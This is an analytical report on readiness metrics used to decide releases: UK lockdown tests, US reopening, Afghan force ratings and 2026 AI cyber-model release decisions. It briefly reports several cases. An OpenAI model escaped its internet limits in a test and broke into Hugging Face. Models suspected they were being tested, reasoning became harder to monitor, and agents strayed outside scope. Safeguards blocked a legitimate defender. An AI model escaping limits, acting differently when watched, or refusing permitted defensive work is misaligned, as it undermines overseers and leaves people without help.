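None of the tests had a numerical threshold, and the government itself would judge whether the country had passed. The first and fourth tests came closest to being readiness metrics. The second and third measured the threat, and the fifth was a forecast. The Institute for Government's *The government's five tests are not sufficient for an exit strategy* argued that the tests suited the priorities at the start of the lockdown, but that leaving lockdown would require political choices between unpalatable options.

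The fifth test soon caused a dispute. HuffPost UK's *The Five Lockdown Tests* reported that Downing Street had published a document in which the test no longer ruled out any change that would "risk a second peak of infections", but only a peak that "overwhelms the NHS". The new wording let the government accept a second peak that hospitals could handle, and some people took it as a sign that the government was preparing to ease the lockdown.

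But Raab had already said the longer wording aloud on 16 April, so two versions probably circulated from the beginning. He then said that the worst thing would be to ease too soon and allow a second peak, which fits the stricter version better. The condition was loose enough that the government could choose an interpretation later without changing the text.

### A hundred thousand tests a day

The fourth test depended partly on how many people the country could test for the virus. In late January 2020, Public Health England could run only 400 to 500 tests a day. On 12 March, the authorities stopped testing outside hospitals, partly because they lacked capacity. On 2 April, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, set a goal of 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month.

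On 1 May, Matt Hancock announced that the country had reached its target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day, with 122,347 tests on 30 April. PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock claims victory in bid to deliver 100,000-a-day coronavirus tests* reported that this total included 27,497 kits delivered to homes and 12,872 delivered to satellite sites. Without those kits, the total is 81,978.

Full Fact's *Did the government meet its Covid-19 test targets?* (2020) reached a similar figure from data the government published in July. Laboratories processed 83,143 tests on 30 April, excluding research and surveillance tests, which were too few to bring the total to 100,000. They first processed 100,000 in a day on 2 June, or perhaps a few days earlier if research tests are included.

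John Newton, who ran the testing programme, told MPs that officials at Hancock's department had advised his team on how to count, according to The Independent. He and Hancock defended counting kits when they were posted, on the grounds that the programme had no control over them after that. Full Fact pointed out that some kits might never arrive and others might never be returned to a laboratory.

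The total also fell after the deadline. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reported that the government missed the target for eight days in a row after first meeting it. This looks similar to Zou's finding that air was cleaner on monitoring days, with effort concentrated on the days when results were assessed.

The UK Statistics Authority, an independent body that oversees official statistics, objected twice. Its chair, Norgrove (2020), wrote to Hancock on 11 May to ask whether the target referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested. On 2 June he said more bluntly that "the aim seems to be to show the largest possible number of tests" and that this came at the expense of understanding.

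By then the government had a new target of 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. When Johnson announced it in Parliament, he seemed to be referring to tests carried out, but it became a target for capacity. Hancock (2020) told Norgrove on 27 May that officials would measure capacity by asking laboratories each day how many tests they could provide. Two days later, the government added capacity for 40,000 antibody tests to the total. These tests show whether someone has had the virus in the past and are little use for finding people who are infectious now. Reported capacity reached 205,634 on 30 May, but would have been about 166,000 without the antibody tests. Laboratories were using less than half of the reported capacity on the day it first passed 200,000, so Full Fact doubted that the figure meant much in practice.

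### Did the target work?

The government argued in its defence that the target had produced a real increase. In his second reply to Norgrove, on 11 June, Hancock (2020) wrote that his department had built the programme very quickly to meet an urgent need, and promised new weekly figures on its performance. These would include how soon people got their results, which mattered more to a sick person than the national total.

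Laboratories processed 11,896 tests on 31 March and 83,143 on 30 April, about seven times as many. Over the month, the daily total rose by about 110,000 on the government's count and about 71,000 on the laboratories' count, so tests processed by laboratories accounted for roughly 65% of the announced increase.

The target's own contribution is harder to judge. Hancock defended the number before MPs in July (Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). He denied that it was arbitrary, saying that his department had already projected just over 100,000 tests a day by the end of April and that he had picked a slightly lower round number to galvanise the system. If the projection was sound, the country would have done about as well without the target. But officials had also told him they couldn't guarantee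 the figure, so a public deadline may have kept them from falling further behind.

Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, later called the target "an incredibly stupid thing to do". *Coronavirus* (2021), a joint report by two committees of MPs, sided with Hancock. The MPs knew that the total included unprocessed kits but judged the target appropriate because testing had grown so slowly before April. They were more worried that it had taken one minister's personal initiative. Their support for the target seems fair as a judgment about production, but it doesn't show that the same number was a good guide to whether the country could safely ease its lockdown.

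### The decision of 28 May

In *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Johnson (2020) said the country was passing all five tests. Some of his evidence was strong. Hospital admissions in England had fallen from 3,121 on the worst day to 475, and average daily deaths in the UK had fallen from 943 to 256. Confirmed cases had fallen by more than half since early May, even though testing had increased.

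For the fourth test, he cited 119,587 virus tests done the day before, a capacity of 161,214 and contracts for more than two billion items of protective equipment. Laboratories had probably not yet processed 100,000 tests in any one day, so the case for easing the lockdown included the inflated count. Some of the equipment had been ordered but not delivered. For the fifth test he gave no figure, only the expectation that each infected person would pass the virus to fewer than one other.

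From 1 June, the government reopened nurseries, some primary school classes, outdoor markets and car showrooms, and let groups of six meet outside. It had let people meet in parks before announcing that the country had passed all five tests.

A second wave in the autumn put more people in hospital and killed more than the first. On 20 January 2021, the UK reported 1,820 deaths. That doesn't make the June decision a false release, because the wave came months later, after further easing, and a more transmissible variant that nobody knew about in May drove much of it. The MPs could not reach a clear judgement even on the second lockdown, because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

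The fourth test is easier to judge because it promised enough supply for future demand, and testing ran short in September. The MPs concluded that NHS Test and Trace, the organisation set up to test people and trace their contacts, ultimately failed in its aim of preventing further lockdowns. Hallett's assessment in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) was more favourable. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, she found that Britain had entered the pandemic woefully unprepared to test and trace, but that the enlarged system was "extremely effective" once running.

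### Reopening in the United States

On the same day as Raab's announcement, the White House published criteria for states to reopen. Over 14 days, a state was supposed to show a fall in reported symptoms. It was also supposed to show a fall in either confirmed cases or the share of tests that were positive, which gave it two ways to meet the same criterion. Its hospitals had to be able to treat everyone without crisis measures, and it needed a strong testing programme for health workers.

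The criteria were only guidelines, and governors didn't wait to meet them before easing restrictions. The New York Times reported on 7 May that more than half of the states easing restrictions had rising case counts, a rising share of positive tests, or both.

Some states also mixed antibody tests with diagnostic tests in their totals, and The Atlantic reported later that month that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did the same. Suppose a state runs 1,000 diagnostic tests and 150 (15%) are positive. It then adds 1,000 antibody tests, mostly on healthy people, of which 30 are positive. The state appears to have doubled its testing, and the positive share drops to 9%, though the outbreak has not changed.

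Much of this mixing was probably careless, but a senior official in Virginia defended it, arguing that other states did the same and that Virginia would look worse in the rankings if it didn't. The state separated the two kinds of test soon afterwards.

### Handing over to Afghan forces

At their Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO's leaders agreed to hand responsibility for security to Afghan forces area by area, finishing by the end of 2014. Although they had set a deadline, they promised the handover would be "conditions-based, not calendar-driven". One condition was that the Afghan forces in an area could do more with less help.

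The coalition officers who rated Afghan units also advised and often trained them. Since 2005 they had used a four-level scale on which the top level, CM1, meant that a unit could operate independently. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, audited the scale in June 2010 and found that the ratings relied heavily on counts of people, equipment and completed training, were inconsistent, and overstated what units could do. Some top-rated units couldn't sustain operations on their own. One police district in the northern province of Baghlan had earned the top rating, but its force had since deteriorated until it barely functioned.

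SIGAR also found that the scale discouraged improvement, because a unit that reached the top rating could lose its advisers and support. Afghan commanders could therefore gain from a bad score.

The coalition had already replaced the scale by the time SIGAR published, and it kept changing the system as the handover went on.

| From | System | Highest category |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Capability Milestones | CM1, able to operate independently |
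| 2010 | Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | Independent |
| 2011 | Same tool, new definition | Independent with advisors |
| 2013 | Regional status report | Fully capable |

The 2011 change of label mattered most. GAO told Congress in July 2012 that it was partly responsible for an increase in the number of units with the highest rating. The new label was defensible because nearly every Afghan unit still relied on the coalition for supplies, aircraft or intelligence, so "independent" had been misleading. But an official who compared the number of top-rated units before and after the change would have seen apparent progress that came partly from the new wording.

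In December 2012, the Pentagon reported that only one of the Afghan army's 23 brigades could operate without air or other military support from its allies. Six months later, Afghan forces took the lead for security nationwide.

### Soldiers on the payroll

The reported size of the Afghan forces was also a readiness figure, and it was inflated. Some commanders kept soldiers on the payroll who had died, deserted or never existed, and collected their pay. In early 2017, SIGAR disclosed that the American military had stopped paying salaries for more than 30,000 suspected "ghost" soldiers. When the coalition began using a new biometric system to count personnel in 2019, the reported strength of the army and police fell by about 42,000.

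This is falsification, as in the Gujarat audits, but the motive was different. The commanders wanted the money, and most of them did not want the Americans to leave. Their false reports would have made any withdrawal trigger based on them unreliable, even though the commanders were not falsifying them in response to a trigger.

Outsiders gradually lost the ability to check the ratings. In October 2014, the coalition classified the summary of its assessments of Afghan forces. In 2017, at the Afghan government's request, it withheld much more, including casualties, the forces' strength and most assessments of performance. It later stopped assessing which side controlled each district, saying these assessments were of little use to commanders. The results had been getting worse. Secrecy had a military purpose, since a list of weak units would help the Taliban. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, replied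 that the Taliban already knew and that the secrecy kept the information from taxpayers.

In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its forces from Afghanistan within 14 months. The agreement's conditions concerned terrorism and peace talks, and did not require the Afghan forces to be ready. On 8 July 2021, with the withdrawal nearly complete, President Biden reassured reporters that Afghanistan had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August to the Taliban, who entered Kabul nine days later.

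Khalid Payenda, who had been finance minister until that month, later claimed that the official strength might have been more than six times the real one, which would put the real number below 50,000. He had fled the country and had reason to blame others, and nobody can now check his figure. The forces were not entirely fictitious, since tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police had died fighting.

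In 2022, SIGAR attributed the Afghan forces' collapse mainly to the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors when those forces couldn't sustain themselves. The Afghan air force, for example, couldn't keep its aircraft flying without the contractors. The coalition had rated Afghan units while they still had this help, so even an honest rating would have been a poor guide to how they would fight without it.

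### Triggering a decision or justifying it

One can reply that U.S. presidents chose the withdrawal dates for political reasons, not because of these Afghan numbers, which officials quoted to make the choice look prudent.

A metric triggers a decision if a different reading would have led to a different decision. It justifies a decision if officials have already made up their minds and cite the number in support. The two can look identical when the reading is good, but a bad reading delays the decision only if the metric is a trigger.

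The Afghan readiness ratings mostly served to justify decisions rather than influence them. In January 2013, a month after the Pentagon reported that only one of 23 Afghan brigades could operate alone, Presidents Obama and Karzai moved the nationwide handover of the combat lead up from summer to spring. Readiness did influence at least one later decision. In October 2015, Obama slowed the withdrawal because the Afghan forces were not yet strong enough. The Taliban had seized the city of Kunduz two weeks earlier, and that probably persuaded him more than any rating.

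The British case is less clear. Johnson said on 28 May that the changes were ready by 1 June "as we had hoped", which suggests that the date came first. But deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, and he might well have waited if they hadn't. The testing figure almost certainly didn't decide the matter, because the fourth test had no threshold and he could have called 83,000 tests a day sufficient as easily as 119,587.

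A metric used only to justify a decision already made can still suffer a Goodhart effect, because officials with a fixed date need a good number by then. Better measurement might prevent a mistaken release when the metric actually triggers the decision. When officials have already decided, it mainly makes the decision more embarrassing, and they may respond by classifying the results. A written trigger would constrain a government more than the five tests did, but the same government could usually amend it.

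### What went wrong in each case

Outright false figures played the smallest part in these cases. The clearest examples are the Afghan payrolls, where the false entries came from theft. Britain's test total was misleading because it counted kits that had only been posted, but the health department disclosed this on its website.

Definitions changed in all three countries: posted kits and then capacity in Britain, antibody tests in the United States, and "independent with advisors" in Afghanistan. Each change raised the figure, and somebody had a respectable reason for it. Officials can publicly defend broadening a category in a way they can't defend fraud, such as adding non-existent soldiers to a list. That may be why changes of definition are more common in these cases, although they may also just be easier to find.

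Officials set aside the stated condition in many American states and eventually in Afghanistan, so a better metric would not have helped in those cases. The American states could at least close bars again when cases rose in the summer, and England went back into lockdown twice. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so releasing one is more like withdrawing from Afghanistan than lifting a lockdown.

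Histories like these can show that a mechanism exists and how it works. For example, they can show that a department under pressure to reach a number may change what it counts. They can't show how often this happens, because failures are investigated much more often than successes. Suppose governments relax 100 restrictions and 10 of those decisions are failures. If investigators write up nine of the failures and five of the 90 successes, a reader will find 14 cases, 64% of them failures, when the true failure rate is 10%.

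### England's exit in 2021

England's exit from its third lockdown is a better example. In February 2021, the government published a plan with four steps and four new tests: that vaccination was going well, that the vaccines were preventing hospital admissions and deaths, that infections did not threaten to overwhelm hospitals, and that new variants had not changed the risks. The second test required evidence that the vaccines worked, in addition to the coverage considered in the first. The government also left at least five weeks between steps so it could see the results of each before taking the next.

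On 14 June, a week before the last step was due, Johnson postponed it by four weeks because a new variant, Delta, was spreading quickly. He plainly wanted to go ahead, but delayed because of an unfavourable reading. By the time he lifted most of the remaining restrictions on 19 July, about two-thirds of adults had received two doses. Health officials estimated that two doses prevented more than 90% of hospital admissions from Delta.

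Many scientists called the decision reckless. But through the autumn, daily hospital admissions stayed at or below roughly a quarter of January's peak, and hospitals coped, though under strain. Calling this safe would be an overstatement, since more than 100 people a day were still dying for much of that time. The government's condition held until December, when another variant, Omicron, arrived and ministers brought back some restrictions.

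## How AI developers and governments decided on release in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back their strongest cybersecurity models and set conditions for wider release. These conditions concerned the models and the people asking to use them, unlike England's tests for leaving its last lockdown, which were about the state of the country. Both companies wanted defenders to have time to prepare, but neither made preparedness the test for wider release.

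### Mythos and Fable

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, through Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organisations were supposed to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers had a comparable model. This was an adaptation buffer in Toner's sense, though a single company decided who could use it.

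On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that it would release the model generally once it had developed "the far stronger safeguards we need", meaning measures that stop people from misusing a model. It said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that check each request and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic did not make the release depend on patching, though it did say it would publish much more detail about the flaws once people had widely installed the fixes.

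Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and repeated that general access required "highly robust safeguards", which, as far as the company knew, no AI developer had yet built. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. A trigger tied to slow-moving defences might not have been met in that time.

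A week later, Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but automatically passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

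Oddly, safeguards that nobody had built on 2 June were ready on 9 June. The work must have been well advanced, because Anthropic later said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Fable 5 also seems to have met an easier standard. In its June statement, Anthropic said it was difficult to make safeguards precise enough to prevent attacks while allowing helpful security work, and Fable 5 largely avoided that difficulty by blocking most of both. Anthropic had given no number or named test for its condition, so outsiders couldn't check on either date whether it was met.

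Making release conditional on patching would have led to a different decision. Only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had a recorded fix by November, so a rule requiring fixes for half of them would still have blocked Fable 5's release.

### The American suspension

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

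Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak the company reviewed consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about and that other public models could also find. It argued that nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the order's standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

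That may well be right, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in resuming sales. Officials cleared Mythos 5 first. On 27 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted, and took this as a sign that the government remained wary of broad release even with Anthropic's limits on the technology. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials had also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, and lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its restrictions on Anthropic.

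Hospitals and power grids can't have become much harder to attack in less than three weeks, so better defences probably had little to do with the reversal. Earlier, when the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, officials cited a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

### Wider access to Mythos by December

From August, Anthropic gave more people the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when users can steer a model directly. Business customers could therefore use Claude Security to run Mythos 5 over their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they couldn't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic planned to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way.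 It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations securing open-source software.

Direct access widened in October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invited security professionals to apply for one of three levels, all including Mythos 5.1. By then Anthropic was deciding on access mainly by checking who applicants were and what they wanted to do.

The public version also became less restrictive. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, but that reduction alone doesn't establish this. For example, if the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them from attackers, and the new one blocks 400, the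 safeguards have become more precise if those 400 include all 50 from attackers, but if they include only 20, the other 30 now get through. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which requests were malicious, and Anthropic is in the best position to find out.

Tests of the model's own behaviour have a similar weakness. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a condition based on its safety record can have the same problem that Zou found in air monitoring.

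On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that American public-sector security teams that had passed Anthropic's checks could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service. Anthropic said that some participants in its pilot programme had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic published neither their severity nor the share that had been fixed. That share was the most important number for judging whether the head start had made software safer, and officials still lacked it eight months after the restricted launch.

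### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI gave access to many more people from the start. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest levels of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which covered thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, The Standard reported. OpenAI said it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted automated checks that would approve as many legitimate defenders as possible. It still had to design those checks and choose what each level allowed. With its next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access, from the ordinary model to a more permissive version for authorised attacks on a client's systems.

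By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two levels. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block security work. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often the models carried out advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the filters made little difference on these requests because Sol itself still refused nearly all of them.

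To join, users had to prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations. From September, individuals also needed a physical security key. A security consultant's admission did not depend on whether, for example, a water company had patched its systems.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level, a written danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

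The word "hardened" makes the threshold depend a little on society's defences. If the operators of critical systems fixed enough flaws, a model could in principle drop below Critical without any change to the model. This is the closest either company came to a readiness condition. But OpenAI gives no figure for "many". It also made the first assessment itself, with the help of experts, before inviting government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

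OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and put a monitor on every use of the model as an agent to read its reasoning and interrupt risky actions. It also delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September it released Astra broadly but restricted its most powerful cyber abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Astra was better behaved overall than its predecessor but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. It was therefore uncertain how well the monitor worked, even though it covered every use of the model as an agent.

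On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concerns about misuse. OpenAI rated it Critical too, and planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The conditions again concerned the model and its users. In OpenAI's tests, the model strayed outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Requests sent from other software had to come from approved networks by default. OpenAI also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that couldn't easily afford it.

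News reports disagreed about how much the model had already done for defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners of the affected software patched every flaw included in OpenAI's preview, 948 of them in the Linux kernel. International Business Times mentions 304 critical findings that OpenAI sent to maintainers "along with proposed patches". The two accounts would give very different patch rates.

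### Who set the conditions and judged them

| Decision in 2026 | What it depended on | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5, June | Safeguards on the model | Anthropic, after outside testing |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Apparently, a reported way past the safeguards | US government |
| Wider access to Mythos, August to December | Limits on what users receive; checks on users | Anthropic |
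| Public release of Astra, September | Safeguards, with some abilities restricted | OpenAI |
| Limited release of GPT-6 Cyber, November | Checks on users; monitoring | OpenAI |

As far as the companies' statements and press reports show, nobody based any of these decisions on a numerical measure of how well society was defended. The decisions therefore don't directly test whether using a readiness metric as a trigger would corrupt it, but they do show who would be in a position to define one.

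Companies write most of the conditions for release and can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have before developing or releasing more dangerous models. This version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

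OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These reasons are serious, because one company's restraint achieves little if the same ability is on sale elsewhere. But if a readiness trigger had such an exception, a developer could release a model because a competitor had released a similar one, regardless of the metric.

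Some documented evidence suggests that industry influenced the conditions. SecureBio notes that developers often define the scope of outside tests themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. In early June, the White House chose a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that it did so after pushback from people aligned with Silicon Valley. The companies' motives can only be inferred. Anthropic had a financial reason to release Fable 5, which cost twice as much to use as its Opus models, but nothing in the record shows that this determined the release date.

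The same companies have also asked for limits on themselves. In its statement objecting to the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, leading developers have suggested a coordinated slowdown while acknowledging that none of them could achieve it alone. Like the executives' letter on DNA screening, these requests would place very little burden on the companies unless governments acted on them.

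In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but isn't legally enforceable. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false reports in Gujarat.

### The case against gated access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed in June that AI companies were helping decide which defenders could use the best tools. Some security specialists think this makes everyone less safe.

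In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. There are far more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check software before they release it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI helps it less. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which Saxe puts only a few months behind the best closed ones, and they have good reason to avoid closed models whose owners watch for abuse. Restrictions on closed models would therefore mainly limit defenders.

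Saxe would make closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. This would help some attackers, but he thinks it would be more dangerous for much of the world's infrastructure to run on models under Chinese influence.

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, describes a case in which restrictions did hinder a defender. In July, an OpenAI model in a security test got around its limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. When Hugging Face asked leading Western commercial models to help investigate, their safeguards blocked the requests. It then successfully used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines.

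A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for somebody to approve an application. The case counts less against gated access itself, since a company that had already approved Hugging Face could have helped it at once. But it does show that safeguards can hinder defenders, which a count of prevented misuse would miss. Axios reported in August that many other defenders were meeting high refusal rates, and in November some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2.0% completion rate in OpenAI's own test makes that complaint believable for advanced work, though most defensive work doesn't involve building attacks.

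If Saxe is right, nobody needs to certify that society is ready before a release, because society gets ready by responding to the release. But his argument depends on defenders installing fixes faster than attackers can exploit the flaws, and the patching records give little reason to expect that. He recognises the problem and urges defenders to use AI to clear up old weaknesses such as outdated software, exposed administrator pages and accounts protected only by a password. Somebody would still have to measure whether they were doing it, but the figure would be used to guide security work, not to decide releases. By the logic of Frankel and Kartik's model, people might therefore manipulate it less.

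### Delay that applies only to the public

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a self-described unpolished post from a group that forecasts AI development, objects to delay for a different reason. Its main concern is that companies will use AI systems to build more capable successors, and that one of these could seize power for itself or for a few people. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it for its own research, outsiders' knowledge of what is happening inside the company falls further behind. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos internally since 24 February, more than three months before the public got Fable 5.

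The post recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use, though its author is "far from confident" in this conclusion. It concedes that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over roughly one to five years unclear. Frequent releases teach people what the models can do and let more defenders prepare, while a large jump after a long delay could surprise them. The post adds that attackers may have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking, but that developers can refuse dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders.

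A readiness trigger would usually restrict only what the public can use, so a government could wait for better DNA screening before allowing a release while the developer used the same model to build the next one. By the time the metric reached its threshold, it might measure defences against a model that was already out of date. To prevent that, somebody would have to assess a model before its developer used it for research, when outsiders know least about it.

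### Standing capacity to judge

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, want the government to be able to judge before the next emergency. They criticise the events of June as improvised. In their view, an arbitrary process with unknown standards might reward good relations with the government as much as safety. It could also make a developer that found a dangerous biological ability in its own model hesitate to tell officials who could respond with a ban.

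Leicht and Phillips-Robins would begin with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body of AI expertise, and expect Congress to add money, reporting rules and safety standards later. They are wary of leaving the job to intelligence agencies, which tend towards secrecy and central control. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had suggested that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug makers do, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that such licensing schemes could stifle innovation.

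Their strongest argument is that biological defences take far longer to prepare than cybersecurity defences. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for organisations like Mozilla to patch their own software, but a government that starts on biological defences only when a dangerous model appears will face a long delay or a release into an unprepared society. They want these defences in place beforehand. But the reviews they propose would assess models, and they don't suggest a score for the defences.

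An official body would have less to gain from a release than a developer does, but it would still have interests of its own. The administration that suspended Fable 5 also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and it reversed its decision within weeks. A civil service team with published methods would at least make such a reversal easier to question.

SecureBio wants independent organisations to do more of the measuring. It proposes that the government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and that developers who submit to testing and fix the problems found get some protection from lawsuits. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models. Virginia has ordered a study of a related scheme, in which developers would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

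SecureBio has an interest in such a policy because it produces measurements of this kind and would probably get more work. These measurements can also mislead. On SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests of biological skill into one score, some newer models score lower than older ones from the same developer because they refuse more questions. An official who took the lower score to mean that a model was less capable would underestimate what a user could get from it after a jailbreak.

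Independent testers would make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering test, but they wouldn't determine what happens after the result. SecureBio leaves policymakers to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should follow. In 2026, the developer usually made that declaration.

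## Ways to make a readiness metric harder to meet on paper

A government that wanted a readiness trigger would have to design the metric expecting that AI developers, suppliers and its own ministers might try to manipulate it. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people would cheat a metric before adopting it. Designers of a readiness trigger would probably identify false declarations, neglected weak spots, friendly auditors and rehearsed tests. There are remedies for all of these, but each remedy has its own loopholes.

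### Test performance without notice

Unannounced tests measure what people do with a defence, rather than whether it exists on paper, as declarations and inventories do. Such tests address adversarial failure, because a false declaration no longer raises the score, and causal failure, because new equipment doesn't raise it unless staff use it.

Hospitals provide good evidence of how far readiness on paper can differ from readiness in practice. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills in New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands in which actors pretended to have symptoms of bird flu. Masks were on display in 81% of the drills, but staff both masked and isolated the actor in only 60%, and the clinician who examined the actor wore all the recommended protective equipment in 25%.

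Staff were also unprepared for the new threat. They asked about travel in 80% of the drills, but asked on arrival about contact with sick birds or other animals in only 10%. A decade earlier, *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reported on 95 similar drills in New York City, with actors whose symptoms and travel history suggested measles or another known infection. Emergency departments masked and isolated 78% of these actors, compared with 55% in the 2026 drills. The hospitals and the disease were different, so this doesn't prove a decline, but it is what one would expect if staff had prepared for the previous kind of outbreak.

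Somebody still has to decide what counts as a pass. In *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019), staff at community health centres passed a drill if they gave a mask to an actor posing as a patient or referred the actor to the medical team, and they passed 49 of 50 drills.

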